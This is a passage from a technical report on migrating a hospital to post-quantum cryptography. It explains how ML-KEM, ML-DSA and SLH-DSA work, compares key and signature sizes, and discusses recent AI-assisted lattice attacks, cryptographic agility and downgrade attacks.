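The website already uses a hybrid with ML-KEM for key establishment, which protects visitors from someone who only records their traffic but not from an impostor with a forged certificate. The browser would still establish an ML-KEM key, but with the impostor. This hardly matters for a page of visiting hours, but on the portal the impostor could collect patients' passwords.

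The cost of an attack also affects which systems should move first. Modern protocols normally use fresh keys for key establishment in each connection, so an attacker has to pay again for every connection. A signing key may last for years, and breaking it once allows unlimited forgeries. If each break is expensive, a manufacturer's firmware key is a much better target than one patient's visit to the portal. The same is true for an early quantum computer that needs three days per key. The archive link is an exception, because a single nightly connection carries a full copy of the patient records.

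The Quantum-Adjusted Risk Score, a published method for ranking systems, covers only quantum risk, according to *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*. An organization that uses a score like this should add a separate entry for the systems that would suffer most from forgery today.

There is still a good case for keeping key establishment first. If the hospital learns that attackers can forge P-256 signatures, it can stop accepting P-256 signatures. That might cause a serious outage, but it would end the exposure. The hospital can never recall traffic that someone has recorded. Forgery also requires the attacker to act against a live system, where someone may notice and work out what the attacker can do. Reading recorded traffic leaves no trace, so an intelligence service with a secret attack would probably prefer to use it for that.

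Moving to post-quantum signatures also depends on other parties. A new certificate doesn't stop impostors as long as the other side still accepts old ones, which is why the White House advises agencies to make sure they can configure devices to use only acceptable algorithms. The hospital can eventually do this for its own smart cards, but for its website it depends on browser makers and certificate authorities. Waiting for them before using ML-KEM on the archive link would only give eavesdroppers more traffic to record.

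On the present evidence, the hospital should move key establishment on the archive link and the portal first, and start work on signatures now instead of in 2030. While the network team works on those connections, other staff can question the pump maker, stop buying pumps with fixed RSA keys as soon as alternatives are on sale, and begin the smart-card project. If the agencies name P-256, the portal's certificate comes next. If they name RSA, the pumps and cards come first, and the hospital may have to take some pumps off the network before it can replace them.

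## Choosing the replacement algorithms

NIST has approved only one post-quantum algorithm for key establishment, ML-KEM, so the hospital only has to choose a parameter set for its archive link and patient portal. For signatures, it also has to choose an algorithm. ML-DSA suits most uses, while hash-based signatures suit firmware, because manufacturers sign it rarely and the signatures may have to stay secure for decades. Symmetric ciphers such as AES can mostly stay.

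### How ML-KEM works

ML-KEM is a key-encapsulation mechanism (KEM). Alice publishes a key, and Bob uses it to produce a new secret and a ciphertext. He sends her the ciphertext, and only she can recover the secret from it. In a web connection, Alice is the browser and Bob is the server.

The security of ML-KEM rests on noisy linear equations. Anyone can solve two exact equations in two unknowns by elimination, but a small error in each equation ruins the method, because elimination multiplies the errors until they swamp the answer. Alice's secret is a list of small numbers *s*. She publishes a table of random numbers *A* and the result

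*t* = *As* + *e*,

where *e* is a list of small random errors. All arithmetic is modulo *q*, which means that only the remainder after division by *q* counts. In FIPS 203, NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024), *q* is 3329. A toy version with *q* = 101 and two unknowns is small enough to check by hand.

To generate her key, Alice picks a table *A* with rows (23, 71) and (45, 16), a secret *s* = (2, −1) and errors *e* = (1, −1). She computes *t*:

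- 23 × 2 + 71 × (−1) + 1 = −24, which is 77 modulo 101
- 45 × 2 + 16 × (−1) − 1 = 73

She publishes *A* and *t* = (77, 73). An eavesdropper who treats the equations as exact and solves them gets (89, 32), far from (2, −1). With two unknowns, the eavesdropper could try every small *s*, but the real algorithm has at least 512 unknowns.

To encapsulate, Bob mixes Alice's equations into a new one and hides a bit in it. He picks small random numbers *y* = (1, −1), *e*₁ = (1, 0) and *e*₂ = −1. To send a 1 he adds 51, about half of 101, and to send a 0 he adds nothing. Sending a 1, he computes *u* = *A*ᵀ*y* + *e*₁ (where *A*ᵀ is *A* with its rows and columns swapped) and *v* = *t*ᵀ*y* + *e*₂ + 51:

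- first part of *u*: 23 − 45 + 1 = −21, which is 80 modulo 101
- second part of *u*: 71 − 16 + 0 = 55
- *v*: 77 − 73 − 1 + 51 = 54

To decapsulate, Alice computes *v* − *s*ᵀ*u* = 54 − (2 × 80 − 55) = −51, which is 50 modulo 101. Since 50 is close to 51, the bit is 1. A result close to 0 or 101 would have meant 0. The method works because the large terms containing *A* cancel, leaving

*v* − *s*ᵀ*u* = 51 + *e*ᵀ*y* + *e*₂ − *s*ᵀ*e*₁.

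Everything after the 51 is a product or sum of small numbers, and here it comes to −1.

The real algorithm replaces each number with a polynomial that has 256 coefficients, so one exchange carries 256 bits. The modulus 3329 is a prime equal to 13 × 256 + 1, which allows fast multiplication of these polynomials. *A* has two, three or four rows, depending on the size of ML-KEM. In the middle size, ML-KEM-768, *t* consists of three polynomials with 12 bits per coefficient, or 1,152 bytes. Alice also sends a 32-byte seed from which Bob can regenerate *A*, which brings her public key to 1,184 bytes. Very rarely, the noise adds up enough that the two sides get different keys. NIST puts the chance at about 2⁻¹³⁹ for the smallest size and lower for the others.

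The toy version has a weakness that ML-KEM fixes. An attacker could send Alice altered ciphertexts, raising *v* one step at a time until her bit flipped. That would reveal *s*ᵀ*u* exactly, giving the attacker a noise-free equation about *s*. To prevent this, Bob hashes his 256 random bits together with a hash of Alice's key, and derives both the shared key and his "random" numbers *y*, *e*₁ and *e*₂ from the result. Alice recovers the bits, repeats Bob's computation and compares the resulting ciphertext with the one she received. If they differ, she outputs an unrelated key and no error message, so the attacker sees the connection fail but doesn't learn why. NIST forbids software from returning the result of the comparison in any form.

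### How ML-DSA and SLH-DSA work

ML-DSA also uses noisy linear equations. The signer keeps two lists of small numbers, *s*₁ and *s*₂, secret and publishes *A* and *t* = *As*₁ + *s*₂. To sign a message, the signer picks a random list *y*, computes *Ay*, and hashes a rounded version of it together with the message to get a challenge *c*. The main part of the signature is *z* = *y* + *cs*₁. A verifier computes *Az* − *ct*, which equals *Ay* − *cs*₂. This is close to *Ay*, so rounding it and hashing it with the message should give *c* again.

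The signer has to make sure *z* doesn't reveal the secret. Suppose *y* lies between −10 and 10, and *cs*₁ between −3 and 3. If an observer saw *z* = 13, they would know *cs*₁ was 3. The signer therefore publishes *z* only if it lies between −7 and 7, where every value is equally likely whatever the secret is. Otherwise, the signer starts again with a new *y*. ML-DSA typically needs four or five attempts per signature, so signing times vary.

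This masking makes the signatures large. In the middle size, ML-DSA-65, *z* has 1,280 coefficients of 20 bits each, which take up 3,200 of the signature's 3,309 bytes. An elliptic-curve signature is just two 32-byte numbers. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (FIPS 204) bases the security of ML-DSA on the difficulty of recovering the secret from the noisy equations and of finding small numbers that satisfy equations tied to a hash. NIST describes the second problem as a nonstandard variant of a known lattice problem.

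SLH-DSA, which NIST specifies in FIPS 205, uses only hash functions. Its basic part is a one-time signature, whose key is safe for only one message. The signer hashes a secret value 15 times and publishes the last result. To sign a digit between 0 and 15, say 6, the signer reveals the value after six hashes, and the verifier hashes it nine more times to check that it matches the published result. Anyone could hash a revealed value forward to sign a higher digit, so the signer also signs a checksum that falls when the digits rise.

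To sign many messages, the signer needs many one-time keys. The signer hashes the public halves of these keys in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value remains as the public key. SLH-DSA stacks several layers of these trees. Its smallest version, SLH-DSA-128s, has 2⁶³ positions at the bottom, and a hash assigns each message to one of them. Two messages will rarely share a position, and the bottom layer uses a scheme that tolerates a few repeats, so the signer doesn't have to record which keys it has used.

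A verifier starts with the message and computes a series of values leading to the public key, so the signature must contain every other value needed along the way. An SLH-DSA-128s signature contains 245 values from one-time signatures, 63 from the trees, 182 from the bottom scheme and one random value. Each of these 491 values is 16 bytes long, so the signature is 7,856 bytes.

### Sizes and security categories

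NIST sorts post-quantum algorithms into security categories because nobody can predict the speed, cost or memory of future quantum computers well enough to measure security in bits. An algorithm in category 1 should be at least as hard to break as AES-128, one in category 3 as hard as AES-192, and one in category 5 as hard as AES-256. Breaking a category 2 algorithm should be at least as hard as finding two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

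| Key establishment | Category | Public key | Private key | Ciphertext or reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve25519 | Quantum-vulnerable | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| P-256 | Quantum-vulnerable | 64 | 32 | 64 |
| RSA-2048 | Quantum-vulnerable | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| RSA-3072 | Quantum-vulnerable | 384 | 384 | 384 |
| ML-KEM-512 | 1 | 800 | 1,632 | 768 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 3 | 1,184 | 2,400 | 1,088 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 5 | 1,568 | 3,168 | 1,568 |

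| Signatures | Category | Public key | Private key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | Quantum-vulnerable | 64 | 32 | 64 |
| RSA-2048 | Quantum-vulnerable | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| RSA-3072 | Quantum-vulnerable | 384 | 384 | 384 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2 | 1,312 | 2,560 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3 | 1,952 | 4,032 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 5 | 2,592 | 4,896 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 1 | 32 | 64 | 7,856 |
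| SLH-DSA-128f | 1 | 32 | 64 | 17,088 |
| SLH-DSA-192s | 3 | 48 | 96 | 16,224 |
| SLH-DSA-192f | 3 | 48 | 96 | 35,664 |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 5 | 64 | 128 | 29,792 |
| SLH-DSA-256f | 5 | 64 | 128 | 49,856 |

The RSA and elliptic-curve sizes leave out formatting, which adds a little. The SLH-DSA rows follow a list by the security company Quarkslab. The "s" versions have smaller signatures and the "f" versions sign faster. Each version comes in two forms, one for each NIST hash family, for a total of 12.

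Several official documents misstate these sizes. In memorandum M-26-15, the White House warns agencies that ML-DSA signatures of "~1–2 KB" can strain bandwidth. They are actually 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, so a 2,048-byte buffer couldn't hold even the smallest. The memorandum's figure matches the public key sizes of ML-DSA-44 and ML-DSA-65, which may be where it came from. The memorandum also lists SLH-DSA signatures as tens of kilobytes, which is too high for SLH-DSA-128s.

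Engineers should take algorithm names and sizes from the final FIPS because some slides and drafts contain errors. Regenscheid's March slides give 4,595 bytes for an ML-DSA-87 signature, which was the size in the competition entry that became ML-DSA. That is 32 bytes too short, and FIPS 204 requires software to reject any signature of the wrong length. According to a note in NIST's *Historical FAQs*, the draft of FIPS 204 also had wrong sizes for signatures and private keys. The copy of the draft transition report that NAESB reproduced lists "ML-DSA-768" and "ML-DSA-1024", which do not exist, instead of ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024.

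### Which size of ML-KEM to use

In FIPS 203, NIST recommends ML-KEM-768 as the default because it offers a large security margin with reasonable performance. It also says that organizations protecting data for the first time should use the strongest possible size, partly to avoid another costly change later. These recommendations are in tension, and the sensible reading is to start from ML-KEM-768 and use ML-KEM-1024 wherever the extra bytes don't matter.

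NSA gives operators of national security systems less choice. CNSA 2.0 specifies the largest sizes, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, at every level of classification. Most of the internet has settled on ML-KEM-768, usually in a hybrid with Curve25519. This is presumably the hybrid that Valsorda found NSA now permits. If so, the agency has also relaxed its rule on size, at least for now.

The two ends of a connection must use the same ML-KEM size. A defense contractor whose server supports only ML-KEM-1024 would meet NSA's requirements, but the server could not connect with browsers that offer only ML-KEM-768. A buyer that serves both defense customers and users of those browsers should ask for products that support both sizes. Civilian rules allow this because NIST approves all three ML-KEM sizes for sensitive unclassified federal systems.

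ML-KEM-768 is the obvious choice for the hospital's portal because patients' browsers already support it. ML-KEM-1024 is a good choice for the archive link, which carries records that must stay secret for 25 years. It adds only 864 bytes more than ML-KEM-768 to each nightly connection and would provide a larger security margin if attacks on lattices improve. If the archive company supports only ML-KEM-768, the hospital should use that now instead of waiting.

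ML-KEM-512 makes sense mainly for devices with very little memory or bandwidth. According to an evaluation for CRYPTREC (2026), the Japanese government's program for assessing cryptography, ML-KEM is secure and faster than traditional algorithms, and its larger keys and ciphertexts may cause difficulty only on memory-constrained devices. The evaluation's approval for government use is conditional on strong protection against side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from a device's timing or power use and which larger parameter sets don't prevent.

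Private keys can take up less space than the table shows. NIST lets a device store only the 64 random bytes it used to generate an ML-KEM key and recompute the key when needed. This saves 2,336 bytes for ML-KEM-768 but requires some extra computation, and the device must protect the 64 bytes as carefully as the key itself.

### Which signature algorithm to use

ML-DSA is the natural replacement for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures on certificates, logins and documents. It is fast, and a signer can use the same key any number of times. Browser makers and certificate authorities will largely decide which ML-DSA size the portal's certificate uses.

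The hospital has more say over its smart cards. Cards are short-lived, so they need a smaller security margin than pumps do, and ML-DSA-44 or ML-DSA-65 should be enough. The quality of the card matters more than which of the two it uses. Under FIPS 204, a weaker random number generator can lower ML-DSA-44 from security category 2 to category 1. NIST also permits signing without fresh randomness, but advises against it on devices that are exposed to side-channel attacks and have no other protection. A thief would have time to run such attacks on a stolen card, so the hospital should ask its supplier which version of signing the card uses.

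SLH-DSA is best suited to signing firmware. Adding a 7,856-byte signature to a file of several megabytes makes no practical difference. In a 2025 talk, NIST said that one SLH-DSA-128s signature takes 2.2 million hash calls, or about 0.2 seconds on an older server processor. That would be too slow for a busy web server, but not for a pump maker, which may sign a few releases a year. Checking the signature takes only about 2,000 hash calls, which a small device can manage.

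SLH-DSA has the benefit of relying on hash functions instead of lattices. If the pump can never change the key that checks its firmware, the maker has to rely on one algorithm for the pump's whole 12-year life. Cryptographers have studied hash functions for much longer than structured lattices, so SLH-DSA is the more cautious choice. ML-DSA-87 would also be reasonable, and far better than RSA.

NIST approved two older hash-based signature schemes, LMS and XMSS, in SP 800-208 in 2020. They are stateful, meaning the signer must record which one-time keys it has used, but their signatures are much smaller. One common version of LMS can sign 1,024 messages with signatures of 1,452 bytes each.

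The record-keeping is a serious risk. Suppose the pump maker signs a release on Tuesday, its server fails, and an engineer restores Monday's backup. The server may then use Tuesday's one-time key again for a different release, and an attacker could combine the two signatures to forge a third. NIST therefore requires signers to keep these keys in hardware that prevents anyone from copying them out. That rules out ordinary backups, so the maker must plan how to replace failed hardware.

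CNSA 2.0 recommends LMS and XMSS for signing software and firmware, also accepts ML-DSA-87, and leaves out SLH-DSA. A manufacturer that sells to both the military and hospitals might therefore choose LMS or ML-DSA-87 for all its products. One that sells only to hospitals can use SLH-DSA to avoid keeping the record of used keys that LMS requires. The pump keeps no record in either case, so the hospital should ask the manufacturer which algorithm it uses and, if it uses LMS, how it protects its signing keys.

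### What SP 800-227 adds

FIPS 203 defines ML-KEM, but the shared key is safe only if the surrounding system meets certain conditions. NIST covers those conditions in SP 800-227. *NIST finalizes guidance on algorithm class used in post-quantum cryptography* (Friedman, 2025) describes the publication as a breakdown of KEMs as a class. Developers need SP 800-227 because a KEM can't simply replace RSA or Diffie-Hellman in existing code.

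RSA lets a sender choose an AES key and encrypt it for someone else, but ML-KEM derives the shared key using a hash, so neither side can choose it. A program that encrypts one backup for three administrators therefore can't use ML-KEM to encrypt the backup's AES key directly. It has to establish a separate shared key with each administrator and encrypt a copy of the AES key with each one.

The White House makes this mistake easier by labeling ML-KEM "(KEM)/Encryption" in M-26-15. ML-KEM does contain an encryption scheme, similar to the simplified version above, but NIST prohibits using that scheme alone because it lacks ML-KEM's protection against altered ciphertexts.

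With elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman, two parties who have each published a long-term key can compute a shared secret without exchanging any messages, whereas a KEM always requires one party to send the other a ciphertext. This causes little trouble in TLS, where the server replies to the browser anyway, but some messaging systems need a redesign. ML-KEM also doesn't prove who published a key, so the sender needs a certificate or other evidence that the key isn't an impostor's.

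FIPS 203 leaves several other questions to SP 800-227. For instance, NIST requires software to check a public key before using it, but the party using the key may rely on someone else's check. SP 800-227 covers how that party can be confident the check took place. It also covers combining ML-KEM with another key-establishment method. NIST warns that such a combination may lose ML-KEM's protection against altered ciphertexts. Most organizations will rely on a well-maintained library to handle these details, and should be wary of any supplier that has written its own.

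### FN-DSA, HQC and smaller SLH-DSA signatures

Three additions to NIST's standards are on the way. The Federal Register (2024) notice of the first post-quantum standards announced that NIST also intended to standardize a signature algorithm derived from FALCON, now called FN-DSA. It rests on lattices too, but its smallest version has signatures of only 666 bytes and public keys of 897. The drawback is that signing normally uses floating-point arithmetic, which is hard to implement without leaking secrets or causing rounding errors. (NIST bans floating-point arithmetic from ML-KEM because of rounding errors.)

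HQC is a backup for ML-KEM based on error-correcting codes, so a breakthrough against lattices wouldn't necessarily affect it. It needs roughly four times as many bytes as ML-KEM. NIST selected it in March 2025 and planned a draft standard for early 2026 and a final standard for 2027, according to SecurityWeek's *NIST Announces HQC as Fifth Standardized Post Quantum Algorithm*.

NIST's list of publications, as updated on August 5, 2026, included no draft or final standard for FN-DSA or HQC. HQC is therefore behind schedule, and FN-DSA had gone two years without a published draft. FALCON and HQC are separate algorithms, although the White House mentions them in M-26-15 as if they were new settings for existing ones. A product that supports ML-DSA won't gain FALCON through a configuration change.

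The smaller SLH-DSA signatures are further along. On April 13, NIST (2026) released a draft of SP 800-230 with six more versions of SLH-DSA, for security categories 1, 3 and 5. Their signatures are smaller and quicker to verify, but a key can sign at most 2²⁴ messages, about 16.8 million, compared with 2⁶⁴ for the versions in FIPS 205. A manufacturer signing 100 files a day would reach the limit in about 460 years, but a web server signing 1,000 connections a second would reach it in under five hours. NIST intends these versions for software, firmware and certificates.

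NIST tells users never to exceed the limit, so they have to count signatures. This is easier than managing LMS, because they need only a rough total, not a record of every key. If a restored backup loses count of a few hundred signatures, a manufacturer that was far below the limit will still be under it. Comments on the draft closed on June 12, and it was still a draft in August.

None of the three is a good reason to wait. SecurityWeek advised organizations not to delay their migration for the backups, and the December warning strengthens that advice. An organization that wants FN-DSA's short signatures can use ML-DSA now and ask suppliers whether they will add FN-DSA later. Manufacturers whose firmware keys can't be changed have to choose from the algorithms NIST has already approved.

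### What happens to symmetric cryptography

Most symmetric cryptography does not need to be replaced. In the 2024 draft of IR 8547, NIST judged that its approved ciphers, hash functions and random number generators meet at least category 1 if they have at least 128 bits of security against ordinary computers. AES-128, AES-192, AES-256 and SHA-256 can therefore stay in use. NIST planned to disallow the few algorithms with only 112 bits of security, such as the hash function SHA-224, in 2030, and advised organizations to replace them during the move to PQC.

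CNSA 2.0 is stricter and calls for AES-256 and either SHA-384 or SHA-512. A hospital that still uses AES-128 on some connections could switch to AES-256 when it changes their key establishment. This doesn't need a separate project, since both settings are usually in the same configuration file.

M-26-15 seems to contradict all this in a sentence below its table of quantum-vulnerable algorithms: "Symmetric-key-based protocols should also be avoided." The White House gives no explanation. Taken literally, the sentence would rule out TLS, which encrypts its traffic with AES, even though the same memorandum requires agencies to support TLS 1.3.

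The White House probably means protocols in which both sides rely on a secret key they were given in advance, with no public-key step. Organizations have good reasons to avoid these. One with 1,000 devices would need nearly 500,000 keys for every pair to have its own, and a thief who steals a key that a device has used for years may be able to decrypt everything the device has ever sent. But such keys are not quantum-vulnerable if they are long and random, and in 2020 the IETF published a way to add one to a VPN connection as protection against quantum computers.

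This sentence is therefore no reason for an agency to remove AES or to rush to replace a VPN that already mixes in a strong shared key.

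## Whether the new standards hold, and how to keep them replaceable

In December, two days after Anthropic published a new attack on lattice problems, US agencies told organizations to move quickly to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are based on lattices. The attack comes nowhere near breaking either standard, and RSA and elliptic curves are far weaker against a quantum computer. But it makes it more likely that organizations will someday have to replace the new algorithms too. They should still install them now, in a way that makes them easy to replace.

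### The new attack on structured lattices

Anthropic published four papers on November 30, and the proof checker Lean has verified their proofs. One describes the attack, and the other three support the security of lattice cryptography, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

The attack exploits the kind of structure that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. In ML-KEM, each entry in the public table *A* is a polynomial with 256 coefficients, and the arithmetic follows the rule *x*²⁵⁶ = −1. Multiplying by *x* therefore shifts every coefficient one place, and the last one moves to the front and changes sign. In a version with four coefficients, (3, 1, 4, 1) becomes (−1, 3, 1, 4). One list of 256 numbers and its shifted copies can replace a table of 65,536 unrelated numbers, which keeps keys small and computation fast. Lattices without this structure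 are called unstructured, or generic.

Two numbers describe the structure. The degree, *n*, is the number of coefficients in each polynomial, and the rank, *k*, is the number of polynomials in the secret list. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks so far treat a structured lattice like a generic one. The new attack uses the structure, which makes the lattice easier to break when *n* is extremely large.

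Its running time is quasi-polynomial in *n*, which is between polynomial and exponential. A polynomial-time algorithm takes a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³, while an exponential one might take 2*ⁿ* steps. In quasi-polynomial growth, the power itself rises, but only as fast as some power of the logarithm of *n*, as in *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*.

| *n* | Polynomial: *n*³ | Quasi-polynomial: *n* to the power log₂ *n* | Exponential: 2*ⁿ* |
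|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 1,024 | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2⁴⁸ | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |

The number of steps in the real attack depends on the rank *k* as well as on *n*, so the first row does not show that ML-KEM, which has *n* = 256, can be broken in 2⁶⁴ steps, a number that is not out of reach. According to CIRG, the exponent is log *n* multiplied by a polynomial in *k*. At *n* = 256, a multiplier of 16, chosen here only as an illustration, would turn 2⁶⁴ into 2¹⁰²⁴.

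CIRG, with AI models helping to optimize the attack, estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) puts the running time at longer than the life of the galaxy. By comparison, published estimates for breaking RSA-2048 with Shor's method are in the billions of operations, or roughly 2³².

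NIST's way of scaling the standards also helps. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by increasing *k* while *n* stays at 256, and the computation the attack needs rises steeply with *k*. If NIST had increased *n* instead, the larger versions would have added much less protection against this attack than their designers expected. FN-DSA, the lattice signature that NIST has yet to publish, increases *n* from 512 to 1,024, so it deserves particular attention if the attack improves.

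The other three papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. Anthropic also found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices. That is reasonable, because cryptographers come to trust a system by trying hard to break it and failing.

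### How far cryptographers trust the standards

CIRG's 21 cryptographers expect someone to improve the attack soon. They do not know whether the improvements will make ML-KEM or ML-DSA easier to break. They still support the migration, because a quantum computer could break the older algorithms with far fewer resources.

They also recommend choosing the highest security level each application can support. This goes further than NIST's default of ML-KEM-768 and strengthens the case for using ML-KEM-1024 on the hospital's archive link.

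NIST expressed confidence in its standards on December 3 but did not publish its reasoning. Anthropic is more guarded. It told Reuters that the attack had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards, according to a report quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026). Otto reports that the company still ranks both among the strongest public-key algorithms available. The two positions are compatible if NIST means the algorithms as they stand today. But long-term confidence is what matters for the hospital's archive, because it has to stay secret until the 2050s.

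Ryan advised organizations that already use the new algorithms to do nothing for now. He thought a mistake made while rushing to change keys or cipher suites was more likely to expose data than the attack was. He told organizations still planning their deployments to watch for guidance from standards bodies, which NIST supplied two days later.

Aaronson (2026) made the sharpest criticism in *Now It Can Be Told*, written hours before the papers appeared. He argued that the noisy-equation problems behind structured lattices "can no longer be considered quantumly hard" and that the field would have to fall back on generic ones. He had long asked why designers would "dance on the ledge" to get smaller keys, and never got a fully satisfying answer. Once the papers were out, he added in an update, quoted by Tsai, that the computation the attack requires is exponential in a polynomial of the rank,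 so the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that part.

The usual answer to Aaronson's question is efficiency. FrodoKEM, the best-known key-establishment scheme on unstructured lattices, has a 15,632-byte public key in its middle size, about 13 times as large as ML-KEM-768's. A browser would have to send that key for each new connection. Martin reports that about 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare now uses ML-KEM. A less efficient algorithm would probably have spread more slowly. The extra bytes would hardly matter on the hospital's archive link, which makes one connection a night. Aaronson's caution is therefore most persuasive for systems like that one, but NIST has not approved any unstructured scheme, so an organization bound by its standards can't use one yet.

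CIRG mentions in a footnote that other researchers attacked structured lattices in 2026 using OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain computational problems are. These attacks matter mainly because they don't need a quantum computer. They take only slightly less than exponential time, and CIRG doesn't estimate how much computation they would need against ML-KEM.

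A bolder claim, by the mathematician Daniel Simon, turned out to be wrong. He described a polynomial-time quantum algorithm that would have threatened lattice cryptography in general. Within about two weeks, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry proved that it could not work, because an early step discards information that any solution would need. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that their result also rules out a repair. An organization that had stopped its migration when the claim appeared would have lost time needlessly.

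### The July attacks on HAWK and AES

AI had already found a serious weakness in one lattice scheme. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering for standardization, and on a shortened version of AES. Neither attack affected a system in use.

HAWK uses the same family of polynomial rings as ML-KEM. Replacing *x* with −*x* in such a ring flips the sign of every second coefficient but leaves the rules of arithmetic unchanged. Claude Mythos Preview, working with a human researcher, used this symmetry to roughly halve the dimension of the lattice problem that an attacker has to solve. The work took about 60 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026), which gives these estimates of the cost:

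| Version | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Expected work to recover a key | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | Logic gates | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | Logic gates | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers offered as a challenge. Attacking it takes about 2³⁸ steps, or 275 billion, which ordinary hardware can manage. The two larger versions are still impractical to attack. CyberScoop reported that the weakness cut HAWK's effective key strength in half, although the exponents in the table fall by only 28% to 41%. Restoring the lost strength would take much larger keys, and small size was much of HAWK's appeal.

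The attack still takes exponential time, and Anthropic found that it does not extend to other NIST signature candidates or to lattice cryptography in general. ML-KEM's ring has the same symmetry, but its security depends on a different problem, solving noisy equations.

HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack was publicly announced, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. They had known about the attack since June and had weeks to check it, but everyone else had less than a day's notice. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review. ML-KEM and ML-DSA have been studied longer and more closely, but HAWK is a good reason not to treat years of review as a guarantee of security.

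The AES result is less serious. AES with a 128-bit key encrypts data in ten rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure its security margin. Claude improved an attack on seven rounds in which the attacker computes forward from the input and backward from the output until the two computations meet. The full ten rounds remain secure, so the result gives no reason to replace AES.

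### Fallbacks on other mathematics

An organization worried about lattice-based cryptography can already sign firmware with one of the approved hash-based schemes. For key establishment, it has to wait for HQC, the backup, which is unfinished (Bureaucracy Times, *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built*, 2026).

CIRG encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations. The common pairing of ML-KEM with an elliptic curve guards against an attack on ML-KEM that runs on ordinary computers, but not against a quantum attack like Anthropic's, because a quantum computer able to run it could break the curve too. The archive link connects only two parties, so the hospital and the archive company could also exchange a long random key in person and mix it into each connection, if their software supports that. An eavesdropper who broke ML-KEM would still need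 that key.

Fallbacks can develop problems too. Classic McEliece, a scheme based on error-correcting codes, has public keys that are supposed to look random. In August, Ghoshal, Ishai, Jain and Sun found a quasi-polynomial method for ordinary computers that tells these keys apart from random data. The certificate company Keyfactor says this has no immediate consequences for the scheme's security. HQC is also based on codes, but it doesn't rely on disguising a secret code as a random one, so the method doesn't carry over directly. But HQC does use a repeating structure to keep its keys small, much as ML-KEM does.

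No choice of algorithm removes the risk, so an organization also needs to be able to replace the one it chose. Hurst recommends speeding up the planned migration while making sure the organization can change algorithms again without an outage. It may get little warning that a change is needed because, as Anthropic and OpenAI noted on December 5, American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, and others may not publish what they find.

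### What makes an algorithm replaceable

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm without weakening security or interrupting the system. *Considerations for Achieving Cryptographic Agility* (NIST CSWP 39; Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to achieve it. Most of this agility comes from four methods, each used at a different point in a system.

A cryptographic interface separates a program from the algorithm it uses. The program can call a library to sign data with "the hospital's login key" and accept a signature of any length, rather than calling an RSA function directly and setting aside 256 bytes for the result. Programmers can then replace the algorithm inside the library without rewriting every program that uses it. The interface has to be general enough to fit the new algorithm, since code designed around Diffie-Hellman may not suit ML-KEM.

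In negotiation, two systems agree on an algorithm when they connect, with one listing the algorithms it supports and the other picking one. A hospital can therefore add a new algorithm to its servers before all its partners have it, and each connection will use the best option both ends share. Negotiation works only if every algorithm has an agreed identifier and the protocol can carry larger messages.

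The third method is to keep the choice of algorithm in a configuration file, which the White House also tells agencies to do. The new algorithm still has to be in the installed library, so this saves time only if the organization also keeps its libraries current.

Policy enforcement applies one set of rules to many programs. Some versions of Linux, for example, have a system-wide setting that blocks specified algorithms in the main cryptographic libraries. Without such a setting, an administrator may have to disable an algorithm in dozens of separate configuration files and may miss one.

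These measures cost money before they save any. A service with three key-establishment methods, three signature algorithms and two ciphers has 18 combinations to test, and faults can remain for years in combinations nobody uses. A central policy is also a single point of failure, since one wrong line can disconnect every system at once. Small devices may not have enough memory for a second algorithm.

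Some designers avoid negotiation for these reasons. The VPN protocol WireGuard uses one fixed set of algorithms, which makes it simpler to check, but replacing an algorithm means updating both ends together. That is manageable for an organization that controls both ends, but not for a public website, which doesn't control its visitors' software.

### Downgrade attacks

Attackers can also tamper with the negotiation. Suppose a browser offers a hybrid containing ML-KEM and, for older servers, P-256 alone. An attacker on the network deletes the hybrid from the list. The server receives only P-256 and accepts it, so the connection has weaker protection than both sides could have used. In 2015, researchers used this kind of attack to make modern browsers and servers use 512-bit keys, which the software still supported because of US export rules from the 1990s.

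Those attacks worked partly because the server's signature in older versions of TLS did not cover the list of algorithms. In TLS 1.3, the server signs a record of the whole exchange, including the list as it arrived. If an attacker has changed the list, the server's record doesn't match the browser's, and the browser ends the connection.

This protection is only as strong as the signature, which is usually still RSA or elliptic-curve. An attacker who could forge the signature during the connection could remove ML-KEM from the list, but one who only records traffic could not.

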